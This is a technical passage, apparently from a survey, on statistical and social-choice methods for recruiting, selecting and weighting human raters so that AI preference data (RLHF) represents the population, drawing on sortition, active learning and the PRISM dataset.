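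The usual measure of this variety is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of people whom the groups can divide in every possible way. "Everyone over x" has a VC dimension of 1, because it can include or exclude any one person but can't include the younger of two people without the older. Age ranges with a lower and an upper limit have a VC dimension of 2, because no range includes the youngest and oldest of three people but not the one in between. If the VC dimension is finite, a large enough random sample gets the shares of all the groups approximately right at once. For "everyone over x", 185 people are enough to get every share within ten percentage points of its true value with 95 per cent probability, the same number as for a single group.

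Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, applies this theory to issues. There may be infinitely many people and infinitely many yes-or-no issues, and each data point is a random person's view on a random issue, with important issues more likely to come up. The developer has a set of possible models, each of which answers every issue, and wants one that agrees with people as often as possible. The VC dimension of this set, V, is the largest number of issues on which the set includes a model for every combination of answers. If the number of data points is at least

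(c/ε²) × V × (ln V + ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)),

where c is a constant, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model's rate of agreement with the data is within ε of its rate of agreement with the population.

The guarantee has to hold for every model at once because the developer will pick the one that fits the data best, and a model can fit a sample well by luck. The chosen model's agreement with the population is then at most 2ε below the best possible, because the data can overstate the chosen model's agreement by at most ε and understate the best model's by at most ε. The more flexible the set of models, the more data the developer needs.

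For issues with more than two outcomes, Qiu assumes a finite number of issues and scores each model on how well it matches people's rankings. The number of data points then grows in proportion to the number of issues. But even with more data, no method can satisfy probabilistic versions of three requirements together if each issue has three or more outcomes and a model may give any combination of rankings. The requirements are that the method respects unanimous preferences, that its ranking of two outcomes depends only on how people rank those two, and that its results converge as the sample grows. This result extends an impossibility theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow.

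In real rating data, unlike in this model, the same person usually judges many examples. Suppose 40 raters make 50,000 comparisons, and any two judgments by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05. The average is about as precise as one from 790 comparisons by 790 different people. With 40 raters and that correlation, it can never be more precise than an average of 800 independent comparisons, however many each rater makes. Qiu's guarantee also concerns average agreement, so a model that disagrees with a 2 per cent group on every issue can still agree with the population 98 per cent of the time.

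### How many random people make a good decision

*The Panel Complexity of Sortition* also examines how many randomly chosen people a panel needs to make nearly the best decision for the whole population. One case is participatory budgeting, in which people divide a budget between m projects. Each person scores every possible division from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The score never rises when a project gets more money, and it changes only gradually as the division changes.

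If the panel picks the division with the lowest average cost to its own members, a number of members proportional to

(m/ε²) × ln(1/ε)

is enough to bring the expected average cost to the population within ε of the lowest possible. The proof uses the result for many characteristics. It lays a grid of about (1/ε)^m divisions over all the possible ones and treats each person's cost at each grid point as a characteristic. A random panel of this size probably gets all these average costs nearly right, and between grid points the costs hardly change. Taking the logarithm of (1/ε)^m gives m × ln(1/ε), so the panel grows only in proportion to the number of projects.

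No decision rule can work with a much smaller panel. To prove this, the paper constructs "camouflaged populations", which a small panel can't tell apart. Suppose ten projects form five pairs, everyone wants just one project, and each pair has the same number of supporters, who split 51 to 49 between its two projects. There are 32 such populations, depending on which project leads in each pair. A random panel of about 12,500 people would include about 2,500 supporters of any given pair, and most of them would favour the more popular project only about 84 per cent of the time. However, choosing the wrong projects makes little difference. If the budget can fully fund five projects, choosing the more popular one in every pair leaves 49 per cent of people without the project they want, and choosing the less popular one every time leaves 51 per cent without it.

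A similar result holds for fairness. If the panel's decision is in the core, which here entitles each group to a share of the budget in proportion to its size, the decision is also approximately in the core for the whole population. The approximation matters for small groups because the guarantee subtracts ε from every group's entitlement. If ε is ten percentage points, a quarter of the population is guaranteed control of only 15 per cent of the budget, and a group with less than 10 per cent of the population is guaranteed no share.

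In the other case, facility location, each person has an ideal point and the cost of an option is its distance from that point. Let D be the population's average distance from the best option. For any T above 2, the option with the smallest total distance to the panel is within T × D of the best option with probability at least 1 − δ if the panel has

2 ln(1/δ) / ln(T² / (4(T − 1)))

random members. For a 95 per cent chance, this means 51 members for T = 3 and 21 for T = 4. For T = 2, no panel size is always enough. However large the panel, there are cases in which its choice is at least 2D away a quarter of the time.

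The number of members needed to bring the expected cost within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum grows roughly in proportion to t/ε², where t is the number of dimensions. This holds even with infinitely many options, whereas the bound by Caragiannis and colleagues grows with the number of options.

A developer might also offer several versions of a model and let everyone use the closest. Suppose people and versions are points on a line of length 1, and a panel positions the versions to suit its own members. With 100 random members, the population's average distance from the nearest version is at most 0.05 above the minimum possible, on average over the possible panels. But the ratio of that distance to the minimum can be infinite. If everyone is at one end of the line except one person at the other, two versions could suit everybody perfectly, so the minimum is zero, but a panel without that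 person has no reason to put a version at that person's end.

### Finding a diverse committee from few answers

Another way to represent unlisted groups is to ask people who or what represents them. Lindeboom, Brehm and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, study how to choose k of m candidates so that as many voters as possible approve of at least one. In their data the candidates are statements on Polis, an online platform where participants vote on each other's statements, but they could also be applicants for a panel. The problem is maximum coverage with voters in place of attribute values, so the greedy algorithm covers at least 63 per cent of the largest number of voters that any k candidates could cover. The algorithm normally requires every voter to judge every candidate, which nobody will do when there are a thousand.

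If the organisers fix all their questions in advance, they need a number of answers at least proportional to m², where m is the number of candidates, to come reliably close to the 63 per cent guarantee. One difficulty is that two popular candidates may have the same supporters. The organisers can detect this only from voters who have judged both, and there are about m²/2 pairs. On Polis, where the candidates are statements, their number is roughly proportional to the number of participants, so m² answers are about as many as the organisers would get by asking every participant about every statement.

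The organisers need far fewer answers if they can base each question on earlier answers. In every round, Lindeboom and colleagues' algorithm divides the remaining candidates into short lists, adds the candidates already chosen to each list, and shows each list to a random sample of voters. It then picks the candidate with the most support among voters who don't yet have a representative. The organisers therefore only need to know how each candidate's supporters overlap with those of the candidates already chosen. The number of answers grows like m × ln m and doesn't depend on the number of voters. It can't be much lower than m, because if only one candidate has any supporters, the organisers may have to ask about nearly every candidate to find that one.

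The constants still matter. For 1,000 candidates, eight seats and lists of 20, Lindeboom and colleagues say that 432,920 answers give a 95 per cent chance of reaching 85 per cent of the usual guarantee. This figure appears too low, because their formula requires 326 voters for each of the 496 lists used over the eight rounds, or about 3.2 million answers in total. Asking every voter about every candidate would take fewer answers unless there were more than about 3,200 voters.

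The committee can also have quotas, as long as each candidate belongs to only one of the groups with a quota. The greedy algorithm then guarantees only half the maximum. Local search restores the guarantee to about 63 per cent by giving extra credit for voters with more than one representative, because those voters will still have one after the next swap. In the same example, however, local search needs about 950 billion answers for this guarantee to hold.

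Wrong answers are another problem. Lindeboom and colleagues assume that each answer is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, and that asking again gives an independent answer. To reach the full 63 per cent reliably, the organisers then need roughly one question for every pair of a voter and a candidate, multiplied by a logarithmic factor for repetition. For one real discussion with 1,921 participants and 197 statements, their method would repeat every question 32 times if a tenth of the answers were wrong. Repetition helps less if people make the same mistake each time, as the systematic inconsistency in RLHF data suggests they might.

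In experiments, the algorithms needed far fewer answers than the theory requires. Lindeboom and colleagues tested them on 100 simulated elections and 18 Polis discussions, whose missing votes they filled in artificially. With complete and accurate votes, a committee of eight covered about 80 per cent of voters on average. When each voter saw an average of only one list of 20, the committees covered 85 to 95 per cent as many voters as with complete votes. When a tenth of the answers were also wrong, this fell to 70 to 80 per cent, but with five lists per voter it returned to 85 to 95 per cent. These results are encouraging for developers who have little of each person's time, although they depend partly on how the researchers filled in the missing votes. Even the best committee also leaves out some voters, who may all belong to the same small group.

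### Estimating group sizes from comparisons

Developers often have comparisons between answers but don't know which groups the raters belong to. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to infer from the comparisons alone how many people support each answer. They assume that every rater has a complete ranking of the possible answers, and they define a group as everyone with the same favourite.

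The comparisons give an upper limit on the size of each group. People whose favourite is answer i prefer it to every other answer, so their share of the raters can't exceed

uᵢ = the lowest share of raters who prefer i to any one other answer.

If only 20 per cent of raters prefer answer i to answer j, then i is the favourite of at most 20 per cent.

It is generally impossible to recover the exact share of people who hold each ranking from the overall results of pairwise comparisons. For example, in one population, a third of people rank three answers 1, 2, 3, a third rank them 2, 1, 3 and a third rank them 3, 1, 2. In another, two thirds rank them 1, 2, 3 and one third rank them 3, 2, 1. In both populations, two thirds of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, answer 1 to answer 3, and answer 2 to answer 3. The results are identical, even though a third of the first population likes answer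 2 best and nobody in the second does.

| Answer | Favourite of, mixed population | Favourite of, split population | Upper limit u | Probability under the proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Without an adjustment to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, standard RLHF would always give answer 1 here. Kim and colleagues' method, population-proportional alignment, instead gives each answer a probability proportional to its upper limit. Each answer's probability is then at least its group's true share divided by the sum of the upper limits. In the example the limits add up to 4/3, so each group's favourite answer gets at least three quarters of that group's share in either population.

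With only two answers, the method recovers the shares exactly. With M answers, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, so the guarantee can be weak when M is large. Suppose every comparison is a tie. Nothing in the data then justifies giving any answer more than 1/M, but one of the answers could be the favourite of half the raters and the last choice of the other half. The raters who favour it would get only 2/M of their share, or a tenth if there are 20 answers.

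Kim and colleagues also limit what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group with share w can raise its favourite's probability to at most (1 + w)/2. This limit is loose, since it would let a fifth of the raters raise their favourite's probability to 60 per cent. But if no more than half of the raters prefer a minority's favourite to some other answer, the minority can't raise that favourite's probability above one half.

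In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the method gave every film a probability of at least 49 per cent of its group's share, whereas standard RLHF gave some people's favourites no probability at all. Average satisfaction was lower with the method than with RLHF. People preferred the method's choice to a random film 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for RLHF. The method could also estimate the groups' sizes only roughly. Its upper limits on their shares averaged 0.19, although the true shares of 20 films must average 0.05.

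They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on data from simulated raters. When the model had to name a favourite colour, the worst-represented group got 9 per cent of its share, compared with almost nothing under direct preference optimisation. When two groups, of 80 and 20 per cent, wanted different styles of answer, the figure was 50 per cent, compared with 38 per cent under direct preference optimisation. When the groups wanted different levels of expertise, the figures were almost the same, at 14 and 13 per cent. These results are weak evidence about real groups of people, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the groups' preferred answers and classified the trained model's answers.

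A developer who can still change the rating task can more easily ask each rater to pick a favourite from all the answers. This measures the shares directly, at least when there are few enough answers to read.

### Groups that never joined the pool

None of these methods can detect a group that is missing from the pool. Two countries could have identical pools of volunteers even if 5 per cent of people in one belonged to a group that never volunteers and the other had no such group. Any given set of ratings would be as likely in one country as in the other, so an algorithm that sees only the ratings couldn't tell the countries apart, however many ratings it had.

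Population-proportional alignment may even give the missing group's favourite answer a probability of zero. If everyone in the pool prefers some other answer to it, its upper limit is zero. That limit is correct for the pool but too low for the whole population, which includes the missing group.

To find such a group, a developer needs evidence from outside the pool. Census figures can show that a region or age group is missing, but they won't reveal a group whose members share an experience the census doesn't cover. User complaints or interviews with people who declined to take part may reveal one. Once the developer knows who is missing, they can recruit those people directly and reserve places for them.

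## Choosing the next rater while labels arrive

A developer can choose some of the panel after rating has begun. Early ratings show who disagrees with whom, and about what. The developer can use this information to decide whom to ask next, either alongside raters' recorded attributes or instead of them.

The idea comes from active learning, which saves money by collecting only the labels that should improve a model most. In the usual loop, the developer trains a model on the labels so far, picks the items with the least certain predictions, buys labels for them and retrains the model. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out that this normally assumes each item has one true label, which any labeller will supply without error. Under that assumption it doesn't matter who answers, but if people legitimately disagree, the loop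 also needs a step for choosing the rater.

### Picking an item, then a rater

This longer loop is called annotator-centric active learning, and van der Meer (2025), in *Opinion diversity through hybrid intelligence*, describes and tests it:

1. Collect a first batch of labels from random raters.
2. Train a model to predict what share of raters would give each label to an item.
3. Pick the next items, either at random or where the model is least certain.
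4. For each item, pick one available rater and collect that person's label.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

Four rules for step 4 use different information about the raters:

| Rule | Rater it picks |
|---|---|
| Random | Anyone available |
| Label minority | The person who has most often given the label that is rarest so far |
| Semantic diversity | The person whose earlier items were least like the new one |
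| Representation diversity | The person whose earlier items and labels were least like those of the other available raters |

The last three are meant to give minority and majority views equal weight. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a fair society does as well as possible by its worst-off members. The tests therefore measure the model's fit to all raters together, its average fit to individual raters, and its fit to the tenth of raters it fits worst.

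To test the rules, van der Meer replayed the loop on existing datasets, hiding each label until the algorithm requested it:

| Dataset | What raters judged | Items | Raters | Average labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Safety of a chatbot's answers | 990 | 172 | 73 |
| MFTC | Moral content of tweets | 35,000 | 23 | 4 |
| MHS | Hate speech in online comments | 50,000 | 8,000 | 3 |

The next table gives results for DICES with randomly picked items. Divergence is the gap between the model's predictions and the raters' labels, so lower is better. The first column shows how many fewer labels the best version of the model needed than a model trained on the full dataset.

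| Rule | Labels saved | Divergence, all raters together | Divergence, average rater | Divergence, worst-fitted tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.8% | 0.100 | 0.186 | 0.453 |
| Label minority | 32.7% | 0.101 | 0.187 | 0.450 |
| Semantic diversity | 35.5% | 0.103 | 0.186 | 0.447 |
| Representation diversity | 30.0% | 0.142 | 0.203 | 0.370 |
| All raters label each chosen item | 0.1% | 0.112 | 0.191 | 0.425 |
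| Full dataset | 0% | 0.105 | 0.211 | 0.479 |

Asking one rater at a time used about a third fewer labels with little or no loss for most rules. Choosing that rater at random worked about as well as choosing deliberately, so most of the reduction came from spreading labels over more items. Each figure averages only three runs, so the small differences mean little.

Representation diversity is the exception, because it lowered the divergence for the worst-fitted tenth by 18 per cent but raised it for raters as a whole by 42 per cent. Part of the improvement may also be an artefact of the measure. A model that splits its prediction between "safe" and "unsafe" is never very far from a dissenter's label, even if it has the number of dissenters wrong. Van der Meer found that this measure tended to get worse as models learned the true shares.

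Rules designed to find dissent can collect too much of it. After 10,000 labels, about a third of the DICES items had roughly the right amount of disagreement under the label-minority and representation-diversity rules, compared with 27 per cent under the other two. By the end, that share was 64 per cent for random choice and 17 per cent for representation diversity, which had kept adding minority labels. A developer who used those labels to estimate how many people object to an answer would probably overestimate the number.

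On the other two datasets, choosing raters deliberately made little difference. MHS has 8,000 raters, but only about three of them had judged any given comment, so the algorithm had very few people to choose from. The method needs many people with different views who can all judge the same item. A live project could ask anyone in its pool, so it might do better than these replays.

A rule for finding unusual labels will pick out careless raters as well as dissenters. Gruber and colleagues stress that differences between labels reflect both real disagreement and error. They cite work in which raters explain their labels and then judge whether the explanations are valid. This helps separate error from disagreement, but it takes more of the raters' time.

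### Choosing the most informative rater

Statisticians treat the choice of what to measure next as a problem of experimental design. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies this to raters by giving each rater j a reliability βⱼ. If the reward model scores two answers r₁ and r₂, the chance that rater j prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−βⱼ(r₁ − r₂))).

A rater with β = 0 guesses, and one with a high β nearly always picks the answer with the higher reward. For two answers of similar quality, the information in one judgment grows with the square of β, so a rater who is twice as reliable provides four times as much. At each step, the algorithm picks the comparison and rater that together should most reduce uncertainty about the reward model. One version lets reliability vary with the type of prompt, since someone may judge medical answers well and poems badly.

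This reduces the number of labels needed, but it can make the panel less representative. The formula assumes that everyone shares one reward function and differs only in how closely they follow it. Someone who cares about a quality that the shared reward leaves out will seem to be guessing, and the algorithm will stop selecting them. The method therefore suits questions with a right answer better than questions of value. The review also describes models with separate rewards for individuals or groups, which avoid this assumption, but the developer must then decide whose reward to estimate.

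### Sending people where a model predicts badly

A language model can rate every item cheaply, which leaves human raters free to correct it. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, use this in a method called Perspective-Driven Inference. It estimates the average rating in each demographic group separately:

1. Have a language model rate every text.
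2. Spend part of the human budget (half, in the tests) on randomly chosen raters.
3. Train a second model to predict, from a rater's demographics, the squared difference between the language model's rating and the rater's.
4. Draw the next batch of raters with chances roughly proportional to that predicted error, plus a small equal chance for everyone.
5. Update the predictions and repeat steps 3 and 4.

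Simple averages are unreliable when earlier answers determine whom the developer asks next. Suppose half of a group finds an answer harmful. The developer asks one member, and asks a second only if the first says "harmful". The share of "harmful" answers will be 0 per cent half the time, 50 per cent a quarter of the time and 100 per cent a quarter of the time, which averages to 37.5 per cent instead of 50.

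Perspective-Driven Inference corrects for this with inverse-probability weights. If a rating had a one in ten chance of being collected, it counts ten times. In its simplest form, the estimate for a group is

average model rating + weighted average of (human rating − model rating).

If the language model rates emails half a point too polite by the standards of older people, the second term subtracts half a point. The weights work only if every rating had a known, nonzero chance of being collected, so step 4 gives everyone some chance of being picked. The three deliberate rules in van der Meer's experiments pick one particular rater each time and give the others no chance, so these weights can't correct the labels collected under those rules.

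Mehrotra and colleagues judge their estimates partly by "coverage", which here means how often a confidence interval (the range given around an estimate) contains the true value. A 95 per cent interval should contain it in 95 of every 100 repetitions. This sense of the word is unrelated to which groups are on the panel.

They took 1,000 politeness ratings and 1,000 offensiveness ratings from the POPQUORN dataset, and treated each group's average in these as the true value. In each of 20 trials, the method could see 200 of the 1,000 human ratings. The comparison method used the same kind of correction but drew raters uniformly. With GPT-5.2 as the language model, people aged 50 and over were the hardest group to predict:

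| | Politeness, uniform | Politeness, adaptive | Offensiveness, uniform | Offensiveness, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from people aged 50 and over | 9.2 | 12.2 | 21.6 | 25.8 |
| Error for that group (percentage points) | 13.6 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Average error for all three age groups | 6.4 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 6.0 |

The adaptive method helped the oldest group but hurt the others. For offensiveness, the harm outweighed the benefit, since the oldest group's error fell by 0.4 points while the youngest group's rose from 2.4 to 7.3.

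For offensiveness, both methods were far better than the language model alone, whose average error was 14 to 20 points, depending on the prompt. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to answer as a person of a given gender, age and education, its intervals contained the true value only 13 per cent of the time. For politeness, the model alone did about as well as the adaptive method, with an average error of 7.0 to 7.5 points.

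A further test used ratings of sarcasm and a different language model, gpt-oss-120b. It compared ethnic groups:

| Ethnic group | Human ratings, uniform | Human ratings, adaptive | Intervals containing the true value, uniform | Intervals containing the true value, adaptive | Error in points, uniform | Error in points, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 149.9 | 141.5 | 90% | 100% | 2.6 | 3.1 |
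| Black | 22.9 | 31.7 | 95% | 100% | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Asian | 13.9 | 13.0 | 85% | 95% | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| Mixed | 9.1 | 8.3 | 75% | 95% | 14.3 | 14.3 |

The adaptive method's intervals contained the true value in 19 of 20 trials (95 per cent), compared with 15 of 20 (75 per cent) for the other method, a difference that could be due to chance. The adaptive method collected slightly fewer ratings from Asian raters and estimated their average less accurately. Its intervals for them probably contained the true value more often because they were wider.

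The method can help only if the language model predicts some groups worse than others. Mehrotra and colleagues found no statistically significant differences of this kind in three additional datasets after correcting for the number of tests. They ran the method only on the sarcasm data, where the gap was largest, because on the other two it would have been choosing raters based on noise. They advise checking for differences in the initial random sample before choosing adaptive selection.

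Prediction error is also an imperfect sign of misrepresentation. If a group's members disagree strongly, the language model will be wrong about many of them even if it gets their average right. More ratings make that average more precise, but they don't show that the model misrepresents the group. Adaptive selection gives more work to raters from the groups that models serve worst, and Mehrotra and colleagues say that those raters' pay should reflect this.

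### Stating whose preferences get priority

*Who Should We Listen to More?*, a paper from October 2026, makes the priorities explicit. In it, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who has a language model's guess at every person's preference between pairs of answers, and can afford to replace some guesses with true labels. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, gives each person i a score Uᵢ. This is 1 minus the average squared error in that person's labels, where a true label counts as no error. The developer then tries to maximise

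sum over all people i of wᵢ × h(Uᵢ + ε), where h(u) = u^ρ / ρ (or ln u if ρ = 0).

The weight wᵢ lets the developer favour a chosen group, and ε is a small positive constant. The parameter ρ, which is at most 1, sets how much more an improvement counts for people whom the labels represent badly. With ρ = 1, everyone's improvements count equally, apart from the weights. The main experiments use ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, which makes a small improvement count about 2.5 times as much for someone with a score of 0.7 as for someone with a score of 0.9.

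The developer can't know the error in a guess before seeing the true label, so the method estimates it from other language models. If the main model gives an answer a 90 per cent chance of being preferred and the others average 30 per cent, the expected squared error is

0.3 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57.

If they all give 90 per cent, it is 0.09. The algorithm repeatedly picks the label expected to improve the objective most, then updates that person's estimated score.

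This greedy algorithm finds the exact maximum of the estimated objective, whereas greedy selection for coverage guarantees only 63 per cent of the maximum. It can do so because each label improves only one person's score. For each person, the algorithm takes the most valuable label first and gains less from each later one, so choosing the largest remaining gain at every step gives the largest total gain.

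The guarantee does not cover the true objective. If every model assigns 90 per cent probability to the wrong preference, the actual error is 0.81, but the algorithm calculates an expected error of 0.09 and will probably use the label elsewhere. It can therefore miss people whose preferences every model gets wrong in the same way. It also can't adjust its choices, because it selects the whole batch before seeing any true labels.

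Simulated personas supplied most of the feedback in the experiments. In the Roleplay dataset, both the personas and their preferences are synthetic, and a language model produced the labels that count as true. OpinionQA contains real Americans' answers to survey questions, but Ding and colleagues used it only to test the selection of labels and trained no model on it. The table shows scores out of 100 for one collection from each dataset, when the method could replace 20 per cent of the guesses and gave everyone equal weight:

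| | Guesses only | Random selection | Welfare-aware selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay Africa, average persona | 81.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 |
| Roleplay Africa, worst-served tenth | 77.1 | 81.8 | 87.5 |
| OpinionQA Midwest, average respondent | 42.7 | 54.3 | 58.4 |
| OpinionQA Midwest, worst-served tenth | 23.9 | 35.8 | 39.8 |

Random selection also raises the scores because every true label removes an error. Choosing well raised them by about four or five points more than random selection, on average.

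With ρ = 1, doubling the weight of a random tenth of the personas gave them over a third of all the labels and raised their score by 9 to 10 points, but somewhat lowered the average score and the scores of the worst-served personas. Lowering ρ to −5 with equal weights raised the score of the worst-served tenth by less than 0.3 points.

Ding and colleagues then trained models on the Roleplay labels. With 20 per cent true labels, the models achieved 75 to 86 per cent of the average improvement from using only true labels, compared with 50 to 59 per cent for the best competing method. However, the stated priorities about whom to favour hardly affected the trained models. In the two collections where the researchers compared four settings, each score varied by at most 0.13 points.

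In one small test with human raters, 13 people ranked models' answers by how well they suited a persona. The personas were invented, so the test doesn't show whether the method would serve real users.

### When the first labels mislead

Adaptive methods use a small number of early ratings to choose whom to ask next, and these ratings are scarcest for small groups. In the politeness test, an initial sample of 100 would contain on average between four and five ratings from people aged 50 and over, and about one sample in six would contain two or fewer. If those few ratings happened to match the language model's predictions, the algorithm would treat the model as accurate for older people and request fewer ratings from them. The mistake could last because there would be fewer new ratings to correct it. Van der Meer's rules have a similar weakness because they can't identify a new rater with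 unusual views until that person has labelled something.

A developer can limit this risk by reserving part of the budget for random selection throughout the project. Those ratings give a check on the rest that is unbiased for the rater pool, though not necessarily for the population. Starting from a panel that meets coverage requirements or quotas also helps, because each listed group then has enough early ratings for the algorithm to learn from.

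Perspective-Driven Inference requires each rater's demographics, and the welfare-aware method requires a profile of each person. Van der Meer's rules require neither, so a developer can use them to find a dissenter whose group nobody has named, without first inferring groups from the data. But adaptive selection can't supply the views of people who never joined the pool, and neither can weighting a finished dataset. If a few raters consistently disagree with everyone else, the developer can interview them about their reasons and use their answers to recruit others like them.

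## What representative selection changes in the trained model

A developer often already has ratings from a large, skewed pool. They can draw a representative panel from it and train the model only on that panel's ratings, or they can keep all the ratings and give more weight to those from underrepresented groups.

### Selecting a panel or weighting everyone

Let Lᵢ be a model's average loss on rater i's comparisons, a number that rises as the model predicts that person's choices less well. Averaging within each person means that someone who made 100 comparisons counts no more than someone who made ten. For a panel of k people, the loss is

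(sum of Lᵢ over the panel's members) / k.

If a lottery puts rater i on the panel with probability πᵢ, that rater adds Lᵢ/k to the loss with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise. The average contribution is πᵢLᵢ/k. Averages add up even when one person's selection affects another's, so

expected panel loss = (π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + ... + πₙLₙ) / k.

Every panel has k members, so the selection probabilities add up to k. The expected panel loss is therefore an average of everyone's losses, weighted by each rater's selection probability.

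With raters A to E from the earlier example, the panel is A, B and C half the time and E, B and C the other half. The expected loss is (½L_A + L_B + L_C + ½L_E)/3. D is never on the panel, so D gets no weight. The weighted pool also meets the quotas, because a group's share of the weight equals its average share of the seats, and that share is within the limits on every panel.

This equality applies to the loss of one fixed model. Training on a panel can still produce a different model than training on the weighted pool, because the model also learns that panel's quirks.

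The weights have a cost too, because a few people may carry much of the total. Statisticians measure this by the number of equally weighted raters who would give an equally precise average:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the earlier pool of 105 volunteers, LEXIMIN gave five rural non-graduates a 75 per cent chance each and everyone else 6.25 per cent:

| Ratings used | Raters | Equivalent equally weighted raters | Graduates' share of the weight | Share of the five rural non-graduates |
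|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, equal weights | 105 | 105 | 76% | 5% |
| Everyone, weighted by selection probability | 105 | 31 | 50% | 37.5% |
| One panel of ten | 10 | 10 | 50% | 37.5% on average |

Equal weights give the most precise estimate, but it describes the pool rather than the population. Weighting corrects the balance but reduces the effective sample by about 70 per cent. It also makes the result depend heavily on five people, who each have 7.5 per cent of the total weight. The panel is even more concentrated, with each member having 10 per cent.

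Once the ratings exist, weighting generally makes better use of them than selecting a panel does. But a developer who selects the panel before collecting any ratings doesn't have to pay the other 95 people, and can spend the money on more comparisons per person or on bringing the panel together to deliberate.

### Skewed pools and calibration

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of weighting in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. Their method divides each group's share of the population by its share of the rater pool, rounds the weights to whole numbers, and copies each rater's labels that many times.

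They simulated a population with equal numbers of two types of people. Type A is less likely than average to call a tweet offensive, and type B is more likely. If a share p of the original raters called a tweet offensive, the probability is p − β for type A and p + β for type B, within the limits of 0 and 1. The researchers varied β from 0.05 to 0.3 and built four versions of the labels for 3,000 real tweets:

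| Version | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Skewed, fewer labels | 6 | 3 |
| Skewed, same number of labels | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted | 6 | 3, each used twice |

The researchers trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on each version five times and tested it on tweets it had not seen. They measured calibration as the average gap between the model's predicted probability and the share of the original raters who called the tweet offensive. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which uses only the model's yes-or-no predictions, not its probabilities.

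The skewed labels made calibration worse, and the effect grew as β increased. The adjusted labels gave nearly the same calibration as the representative ones. F1 scores hardly differed among the four versions.

In the simulation, away from the limits, twice as many type A labels as type B labels lowers the average by β/3, and three times as many lowers it by β/2. With β = 0.3, a tweet that 70 per cent of people find offensive appears offensive to only 60 or 55 per cent. A model trained on these labels gives the tweet too low a probability of being offensive but still classifies it correctly. The classification changes only for tweets that slightly more than half the population find offensive. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss the effect of a skewed pool, even though a rule that hides anything 65 per cent of people find offensive would no longer hide this tweet.

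The results for hate speech were less clear. Across much of the range of β, the models trained on skewed or adjusted labels were better calibrated than the one trained on representative labels. The design of the simulation probably explains part of this. If 5 per cent of the original raters saw hate speech and β is 0.2, type A's probability stops at 0 while type B's rises to 0.25. The representative labels then average 12.5 per cent and the most skewed ones 6.25 per cent, which happens to be closer to the original 5 per cent. On tweets that divided the original raters roughly evenly, where the limits on probability don't matter, the adjusted and representative versions again performed similarly, and both did better than the skewed ones.

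This was a favourable test of weighting because the researchers knew each rater's type, the type fully determined the difference in judgment, and the type B raters in the skewed pools were typical of type B. These conditions rarely hold for real volunteers. Copying labels also adds no information, so by the formula above, the 12 labels in the adjusted version are equivalent to only eight independent ones.

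### How the sample changes the choice of model

Real raters can also change which model a developer picks. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific in late 2023. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. In each conversation, up to four models answered the participant's opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers matched the US and UK samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they set quotas to give each world region similar numbers. The participants all spoke English and were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

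The models' ranking depended on which people rated them and on the topic of conversation. Random groups of 100 people often disagreed, by chance, about which of the top ten models was best. Rankings also differed by region. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, the smallest Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these regional shifts may be noise, since chance alone can reorder the models in a group of 100. Zephyr 7B did very well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

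Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a group choose one model for everybody. They drew representative groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, and groups of 100 made up only of men, only of white people or only of people aged 45 and over. Each group picked the model it rated highest on average. The researchers calculated how well that model suited the whole national sample and the people each restricted group left out.

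Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. In the American sample, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population than representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white people appeared to choose at least as well for the population as representative groups did, but their choices were worse for people who weren't white. A selection rule can therefore improve the overall average while harming a minority.

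The most popular model in the American sample had only a 45 per cent chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared alongside three others. A perfectly representative panel can find the best compromise among these models, but many people will still prefer a different one.

### Training on a representative panel

In February 2026 Sana and colleagues used the PRISM data to test whether a representative panel changes a model that learns from its ratings. They set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and allowed each group's share to differ from its target by up to a tenth of the target. The largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 people. They computed a LEXIMIN lottery over the possible panels and drew one panel from it.

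The researchers started from Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that had not yet learned to follow instructions. At each size, they trained four versions by direct preference optimisation and left a fifth version without this training. Every training run had 3,538 updates, enough to go through the full dataset twice, so runs on the smaller datasets repeated their data much more often.

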